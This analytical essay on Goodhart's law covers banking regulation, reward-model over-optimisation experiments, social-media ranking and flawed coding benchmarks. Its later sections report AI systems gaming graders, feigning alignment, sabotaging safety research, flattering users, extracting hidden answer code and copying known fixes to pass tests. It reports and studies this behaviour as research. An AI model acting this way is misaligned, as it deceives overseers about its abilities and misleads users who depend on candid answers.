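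In this model, each bank's chance of failure is measured accurately but describes only one part of the system. Actual regulation had this flaw and also mismeasured risk. International rules required banks to hold capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, in proportion to the official riskiness of their assets. From 2001, an American bank typically needed $4 of capital for $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 for $100 of mortgage-backed securities with the highest credit ratings. This encouraged many banks to hold the same securities, some of which turned out to be much riskier than their ratings implied.

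The economist Jón Daníelsson warned in 2002 that risk models could fail when regulators relied on them. If the rules make every bank sell when its model shows rising risk, the sales push down prices, and the models then show even more risk. A model estimated in calmer times would not capture this effect, as the Lucas critique predicts.

Regulators can reply that they no longer look only at individual banks. The IMF (2010) proposed ways to base capital surcharges on how much each institution adds to system-wide risk. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which VanHoose (2011) describes as the country's first body responsible for regulating the financial system as a whole. International rules have since added surcharges for the most systemically important banks and a capital buffer that regulators can raise during a credit boom.

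More capital can help even if banks remain alike. If the two mixed banks in the example could survive losses of up to 20%, the chance of both failing would fall from 4.6% to 0.36%, which is lower than it was for the specialised banks. The surcharges depend on features such as a bank's size, complexity and links to other institutions, but they do not directly measure its similarity to other banks. *Systemic risk prevention policies targeting systemically important banks* similarly argues that policymakers have paid less attention to the structure of the network connecting banks.

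Making regulators responsible for the whole system may not be enough either. The IMF argued that a duty to monitor systemic risk, without the tools to act on it, leaves regulators with the same incentives as before, including the temptation to keep a failing bank open. VanHoose complained that the new American council had held only a handful of meetings, at which agencies squabbled, but he was writing within a year of its creation.

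### Missing comparisons and missing successes

None of these cases has a proper comparison group. British inflation fell in the early 1980s, but it also fell in countries with different policies, so the British figures alone cannot show what the money targets contributed. The Soviet files cannot show how much fraud there would have been under weaker targets, because they contain only cases that somebody reported and officials chose to pursue.

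Sales targets were common in American banking. After the scandal over unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reviewed sales practices at more than 40 other banks, and in 2018 it reported that it had not found a pervasive problem with such accounts. Wells Fargo may therefore have differed in how hard its managers pushed staff to meet targets, or in how long they ignored the warnings.

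Failures also leave more records than successes. Prosecutors, for example, do not write statements of facts about bank branches that met their quotas honestly. The Atlanta Fed, part of the US central bank, points out that regulators face a similar problem, because when they prevent a financial crisis, people may say it would never have happened anyway.

Writers on Goodhart's law discuss Britain's later monetary policy much less. In October 1992 the government began targeting inflation instead of the quantity of money. From 1997, the governor of the Bank of England had to write an open letter to the government whenever inflation was more than one percentage point from the target, and no governor had to write one until April 2007. But inflation was also low in the United States, which then had no formal target, so this success is as hard to attribute to the inflation target as the earlier failures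 are to the monetary targets.

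## Controlled experiments on machine-learning systems

Machine-learning researchers can run controlled experiments on over-optimisation, whereas nobody can rerun British monetary policy with a stricter target to see what happens to inflation. A researcher can copy a system, train each copy harder than the last on the same proxy, and measure the goal at every step without rewarding it. Everything else stays the same, so if performance on the goal rises and then falls, the extra optimisation pressure is almost certainly the cause. However, the goal has to be something a computer can measure easily, which may not be what anyone ultimately wants.

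### Overfitting

Suppose a developer wants a program to recognise animals in photographs. Training repeatedly changes numbers in the program, called parameters, so that it labels a fixed set of examples more accurately. Accuracy on those examples is a proxy for accuracy on new photographs. The figures below are invented.

| Rounds of training | Accuracy on the examples | Accuracy on new photographs |
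|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 69% |
| 10 | 90% | 85% |
| 50 | 97% | 88% |
| 200 | 100% | 84% |

The gap between the two columns is a sign of overfitting. It grows from 5 points after 10 rounds to 9 points after 50, but the program gets better at recognising new animals over the same period. Training beyond 50 rounds makes it worse, though after 200 rounds it is still far better than it was after one. Overfitting means that the proxy overstates the program's ability, but it does not by itself mean that performance on the goal has fallen.

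In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that performance on the intended goal often gets worse if training continues. He proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively leaves the thing it was meant to measure much worse than doing nothing would. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors use "strong" for different outcomes. Sohl-Dickstein extended the idea to schools, science and politics, but admitted that those examples might be facile.

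His own toy experiment includes an exception. He fitted three models to the same ten points on a graph. The model with 4 parameters could not pass through every point but followed them smoothly. The model with 10 parameters passed through them all, but swung so wildly elsewhere that it would have predicted new points badly. The model with 10,000 parameters also passed through them all, and ran smoothly between them.

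With 10 parameters, only one curve fits all ten points, so the model must use it even if its shape is strange elsewhere. With 10,000, many curves fit, and common fitting methods tend to produce a smooth one. The largest model therefore optimised the proxy perfectly without ruining performance on the goal. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that overfitting varies with a model's size and lists larger models as a remedy, so his law is better read as a tendency.

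### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers can usually reduce overfitting to a small set of examples by collecting more. Errors in the score itself are harder to fix, and they can arise when developers train a chatbot on human preferences.

The reward model they use for this learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of two answers to a question about who is president of South Africa. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and the other named Jacob Zuma, a former president. If the reward model gives two answers scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

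1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means 73%.

Asking people to judge a chatbot's answers at every stage of its optimisation would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy's score alone, while recording the gold score as the measure of the true goal.

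The researchers optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model from its original behaviour, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence. If the original model gives answer *y* with probability *q*(*y*) and the optimised one gives it with probability *p*(*y*), then

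KL = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)),

where the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a model originally answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. For best-of-*n*, the researchers calculated it as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they worked with its square root, *d*. The gold score's gain, R, fitted these two curves:

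- best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise.

Multiplied out, the best-of-*n* curve is R = α*d* − β*d*². Its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero at the peak, where *d* = α/(2β) and the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at *d* = α/β, twice as far from the start as the peak. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

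| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, choosing from more than 147 answers is over-optimising, but the result is worse than with no selection only above 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update builds on the previous one. Its fitted curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value.

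Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to those results afterwards. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Proxy models that were larger or trained on more comparisons did better and suffered less from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-*n* did for a similar gain, so KL divergence is not a fair way to compare the two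 methods' optimisation pressure.

If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, the gold score would keep rising, as ability did in the hiring example. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute its fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then overrate answers far longer than any in its training data. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

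The experiment's main limitation is its synthetic gold model, which only approximates human judgement. A language model could therefore raise even the gold score while producing answers that people like less. The gold and proxy models also had similar designs and may have shared mistakes that the experiment could not detect.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that adjust a language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted results from these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the goal was again defined by another model's ratings. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made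 it worse, which suggests that length was not the only problem.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote faulty rewards by hand instead of training models to predict preferences. They trained agents (programs that choose a series of actions) in four simulations and compared the proxy reward with the true reward as they made the agents larger.

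| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True reward in larger agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Gives too little weight to health | Did not fall |
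| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Fell suddenly |
| Video game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Video game | Penalises shooting | Did not fall |
| Insulin doses | Ignores the cost of treatment | Fell, but not suddenly |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy road. Small agents merged, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car before it reached the road. Suppose ten cars would all travel at 40 mph if the agent merged. If it stops, the other nine can travel at 50 mph, which raises the average speed to 45 mph but leaves the passenger in the tenth car stationary. Testing small agents would not have revealed this problem, because the behaviour changed abruptly once agents reached a certain size.

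The proxy that measures speed only near a junction is a case of suboptimisation, since it rewards faster traffic on one stretch of road even when that slows traffic elsewhere. The epidemic result is more debatable. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because the researchers included a penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see the need, and someone who gave that penalty less weight might prefer the larger agents' policy.

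Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to study this kind of failure, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often it happens. The count also depends on how the researchers apply optimisation pressure. In the video game, larger agents did not do worse when the proxy underweighted smooth movement, but longer training on a proxy with that fault eventually lowered the true reward.

These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger language model did not over-optimise more. But that study compared only two sizes, and both models could probably write whatever answers the proxy scored too highly. Small traffic agents may have been unable to find the strategy that larger ones used.

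### How often the goal falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how often over-optimisation occurs by studying decision problems small enough that they could calculate the true reward directly. In some, an agent moved around a grid with rewards or penalties on its squares. The researchers generated a true reward at random, mixed it in different proportions with a second random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

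The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This count includes falls of any size, and an agent may still do better after the fall than it did at the start. The experiments also used randomly generated rewards, which may be quite unlike those that people design. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that calls reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising simplified measures. The survey is mainly about much larger systems, but its claim needs evidence that those systems behave differently.

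Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. They represent each strategy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible strategies fill a shape with flat sides, because an agent that takes one action more often must take another less often. A reward is a direction, and points further in that direction have higher reward.

Suppose a walker in a fenced field should go east but earns two points for every metre north and one for every metre east. The walker loses points at the same rates for going south or west. The fence ahead runs from south-east to north-west.

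| Position relative to the start | Points (proxy) | Metres east (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 metre east, 2 metres north, at the fence | 5 | 1 |
| 3 metres north, along the fence | 6 | 0 |
| 1 metre west, 4 metres north, at the corner | 7 | −1 |

The walker first heads in the direction that earns points fastest, which is partly east, so both columns rise. At the fence, the walker can earn more only by following it north-west, away from the goal. If each metre east had earned two points and each metre north one, the walker would have followed the fence south-east, and both columns would have kept rising. An imperfect proxy can therefore be harmless, and a fall is less likely when the proxy is closer to the goal.

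The school that divided 100 hours between arithmetic and reading faced the same kind of constraint. The geometry explains why optimisation can first help the goal and then harm it, even when the link between strategies and rewards stays fixed. It is less useful for a language model, because nobody can map all the possible strategies and the reward model may score unfamiliar answers inaccurately.

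### How much data a proxy needs

Gao and colleagues found that training a proxy on more comparisons improved it, but they found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

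The highest gold score that a proxy achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This quantity grows very slowly, rising by only 40% with 500 times as much data. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

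Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a model in which answers' gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and *p* the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever term in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. If data is scarce, allowing the model to move further from its original behaviour cannot raise the limit, and if the model must stay close to that behaviour, more data cannot raise it either.

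Beyond this limit, more optimisation pressure stops being useful but is not necessarily harmful. If the proxy scored each answer at its expected gold score given the data, more pressure would never lower the average gold score. Scarce data alone therefore does not explain a decline. The proxy's scores for some answers must also contain errors that better use of the same data would have avoided.

Like Gao and colleagues' work, these experiments are limited because a model supplied the preferences. They also only selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written, instead of training the language model, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

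### Training, selection and prompting

Developers can also improve a score by rewriting a model's prompt, the instructions they give it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares this method with training the model and with selecting from its answers. Its main example is a calculation with five possible answers, whose average quality is 0.31 before any optimisation. The example uses two proxies, one that overrates two rare, poor answers and one that overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. The table gives the average quality after heavy optimisation, calculated from the paper's formulas.

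| Method | Proxy overrates rare answers | Proxy overrates the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selecting the best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the proxy that overrates rare answers, training first raised quality to about 0.67 and selection to about 0.68, and then both over-optimised. Prompting did best because the calculation limited how far it could change the answers. That limit gave little protection when the proxy overrated an answer the model already gave half the time. Which method is safest depends on which answers the proxy overrates and how easily each method can reach them. The calculation uses simple formulas in place of real training and prompts, so it cannot show which method does the most damage in practice.

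The paper also cites a real case in which automatically revising a prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23% to 80%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which made the approval rate a less informative proxy. The system's precision at identifying defects, one measure of the goal, neither rose nor fell.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways quality can change as selection on a proxy score gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that quality has at most one turning point under best-of-*n* selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers. The theorem needs a further assumption about how quality varies with the proxy score, because otherwise quality can turn more than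 once. For example, suppose an answer that scores higher than a fraction *u* of all answers has a quality of *u* − *u*¹⁰ + *u*¹⁰⁰. Average quality is then 0.42 with one answer, 0.55 with the best of 4, 0.45 with the best of 30 and 0.58 with the best of 100. A developer who stopped increasing *n* at the first decline would miss the higher quality at larger *n*.

### When exploiting a grader affects other behaviour

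Over-optimisation curves show performance on the task the proxy was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models that learn shortcuts on one task may also misbehave on others, and that this misbehaviour can persist after safety training.

In a study published in November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat a grader, the program that scores its work. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, choosing tasks whose graders they knew a model could exploit. The model learned to score highly without doing the work properly. It also became more likely to feign agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage AI safety research, although the training had not rewarded any of these behaviours.

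Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved on longer tasks that involved software tools. A tester who checked only its conversations or only the quality of its code would have missed the problem.

In another version of the experiment, the training instructions said that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit it, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, which suggests that the wider effects depend partly on how the instructions present the exploit. The study shows that such effects can occur in a realistic training process. It does not show how often they occur, because the researchers supplied information about cheating and selected vulnerable tasks.

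## Proxy optimisation observed in deployed AI systems

Anthropic's researchers chose vulnerable tasks for their experiment, but nobody does this for the systems that companies release to the public. Failures in released systems are therefore better evidence that proxies go wrong in practice. They are weaker evidence about causes, because companies often change several things at once and decide what to publish.

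| System | Proxy | Goal | What revealed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's feed | Predicted engagement | Posts that users want to see | Researchers asked users about each post |
| Facebook's feed | Points for comments, reshares and reactions | Stronger friendships and greater well-being | User surveys and staff research |
| ChatGPT | Reward signals, including users' ratings | Correct, helpful and safe answers | Monitoring after release |
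| Coding tests | Share of tasks passed | Ability to write software | Reviews of the tasks and of how models passed them |

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it or linger on it for two minutes. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with this kind of ranking than when they saw the newest posts first. They may have spent more time because they liked the posts more, or only because they found them harder to ignore.

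*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the top ten posts from each user's engagement-ranked feed before the user saw them, and the researchers added the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then read both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Twitter did not use these answers to rank posts, so they served as a held-out measure of what users wanted.

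| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Hostility in posts towards the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Users' opinion of their political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Happiness that users felt | +0.12 |

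Overall, engagement ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted, but its choice of political posts was worse by this measure than showing the newest ones.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study recorded their reactions to single posts, not lasting changes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. However, engagement ranking also influences whom people follow and what they write, so it had probably already affected the newest-first feed, and the comparison would miss that part of its effect.

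Ranking posts by what users say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by taking the ten posts each user most wanted from the twenty or so collected. The simulated feed contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. Users' stated wishes would therefore be a poor proxy for anyone hoping to expose people to other views, although a platform with far more posts to choose from might find civil ones from both sides.

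### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article about leaked internal documents, describe the scoring system. It gave a post one point for a "like", five for a reaction emoji and 30 for a significant comment, with adjustments for whether the people involved were friends or strangers.

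Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes and 5 significant comments. It scores 250 points before any adjustments. A post that insults a political party gets only 10 likes, but 40 people write significant comments to argue about it. That post scores 1,210 points because the formula counts these arguments as meaningful interactions.

The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Adapting content to the metric in this way is adversarial Goodhart, like the rat farming around Hanoi. Both organisations relied on Facebook to reach people, however, so they had reasons to complain.

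Facebook's own data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. According to Hagey and Horwitz, people did find posts from close friends more meaningful, but the harm from emphasising comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. The surveys measured users' opinions of their feeds rather than their well-being, so they are only indirect evidence about the goal Zuckerberg had announced.

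Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been falling. By that standard it worked fairly well, slowing the decline in comments and, in most tests, increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt (2022) asks for whom a recommendation is supposed to be relevant: the user, the advertiser or the platform. Facebook's points were a reasonable proxy for keeping people active but a poor one for making them better off. If the company's real goal was activity, the harm to users was an externality, like the smoke from McKean's factory.

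Facebook later stopped giving points for the "angry" reaction. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The Cato Institute, an American think tank, defended the old formula on the grounds that other emojis had earned the same five points and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is a good argument against the claim that Facebook singled out anger for promotion, but an average over all posts is weak evidence about the posts that mainly made people angry. The data scientists' finding is more direct evidence.

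A Facebook spokesman told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is probably true, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the change had made Facebook angrier. Readers also have to rely on the journalists' selection from the documents.

Courts have since considered whether the design of social media harms young people. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and has appealed, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle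 claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

The most relevant evidence about proxies comes from some of Meta's own research. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes studies in which teenagers wished they could spend less time on Instagram but could not stop. For these users, more time on the app indicated that they were getting less of what they wanted. However, the lawsuits concerned much more than ranking, and a verdict about one woman does not show the average effect on users.

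### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and please them. It flattered people, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

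OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

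Suppose a user plans to spend their savings on a doubtful business and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. The scores below are invented.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 8 | 6 |
| User feedback | 4 | 9 |
| Combined, with 20% weight on user feedback | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Combined, with 30% weight on user feedback | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The main signal always scores the candid answer higher, but a small increase in the weight on user feedback is enough to make the flattering answer score higher overall. Training then makes flattering answers more common.

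In OpenAI's tests before release, the updated model did well on standard sets of questions, none of which measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. Those who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

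The trial with users was a weak safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but did not depend on those ratings.

OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A user may give a good rating to a response that calls their business plan brilliant, but regret the praise a year later.

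OpenAI's account is more believable because the company had little to gain from admitting the mistake. But it described its diagnosis as early and published no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. Outside researchers cannot remove the user ratings and repeat the training to see whether the problem disappears, as they could in an experiment like Gao and colleagues'. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI thought the previous version was better for users.

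### Three ways a test score can mislead

Wang and colleagues classify reward hacking by what the model exploits. A sycophantic model exploits superficial features of an answer that raters like. At the other extreme, a model may interfere with the tests, files or tools that determine its score. Such interference has become a practical problem in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. A high benchmark score can be misleading for three reasons.

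- The model exploits the test, like a pupil who finds the answer key.
- The developer tunes the model to the test, like a teacher who drills pupils on the questions they expect.
- The test is faulty, like an exam with mistakes in its marking scheme. It may reject good answers or accept bad ones, even if nobody is trying to raise the score.

Flawed scoring and leaked test questions need different remedies. Hiding the answers from an AI system leaves flawed scoring in place, and a system that has already seen the questions can still get an inflated score after the scoring is corrected.

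### How much GPT-5.6 Sol can do

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

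METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

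| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds within the rules twice, fails twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts and 80% if METR counts cheating as success. The 20% figure is too low if the model could have solved any of the six tasks without cheating, and the 80% figure is too high if there were any it could not have solved that way. The 50% figure is based on only four attempts, which may not be typical.

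METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The score had therefore become much less informative, but this is not evidence that the model was worse at programming than earlier models.

METR thinks that how much a model cheats depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. METR can also count only the cheating it detects, so a later model that appears to cheat less may have improved, or it may have become better at avoiding detection. METR said it would be more worried about a model whose misbehaviour suddenly became hard to find.

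OpenAI reviewed METR's findings before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each one, a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. A solution passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. By early 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%.

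In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Because OpenAI selected problems that a model often got wrong, this rate does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty ones still make up about 16% of it. If no model could legitimately pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

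OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions from memory. Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing that developers tuned models to a test, but it is evidence only of exposure. Many developers collect training data from the public websites where the solutions appear, so models could have learned them without anyone intending it.

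The faulty tests understate models' ability, while exposure to the answers inflates their scores. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond its evidence, because the audit did not measure how much of the rise in scores came from exposure.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and one by software engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole benchmark, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI's also includes tasks whose tests accept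 incomplete work.

The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Lenient tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the solutions could explain some of these passes.

Some models also exploited SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the test after discovering this. A study by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it passed, according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes,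 the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The fall is smaller than the 63% might suggest. Before Cursor blocked access, the model looked up the fix in about 55% of all tasks and solved another 32% without doing so. If it could still solve that 32% afterwards, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it had previously looked up the fix. A model that copies a solution may therefore have been able to find one itself. Whether copying counts as cheating depends on the rules, since programmers at work are normally expected to look for an existing fix.

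### What the agents were trying to do

Seeing that a model has raised its score improperly is easier than establishing why. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to understand how a scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

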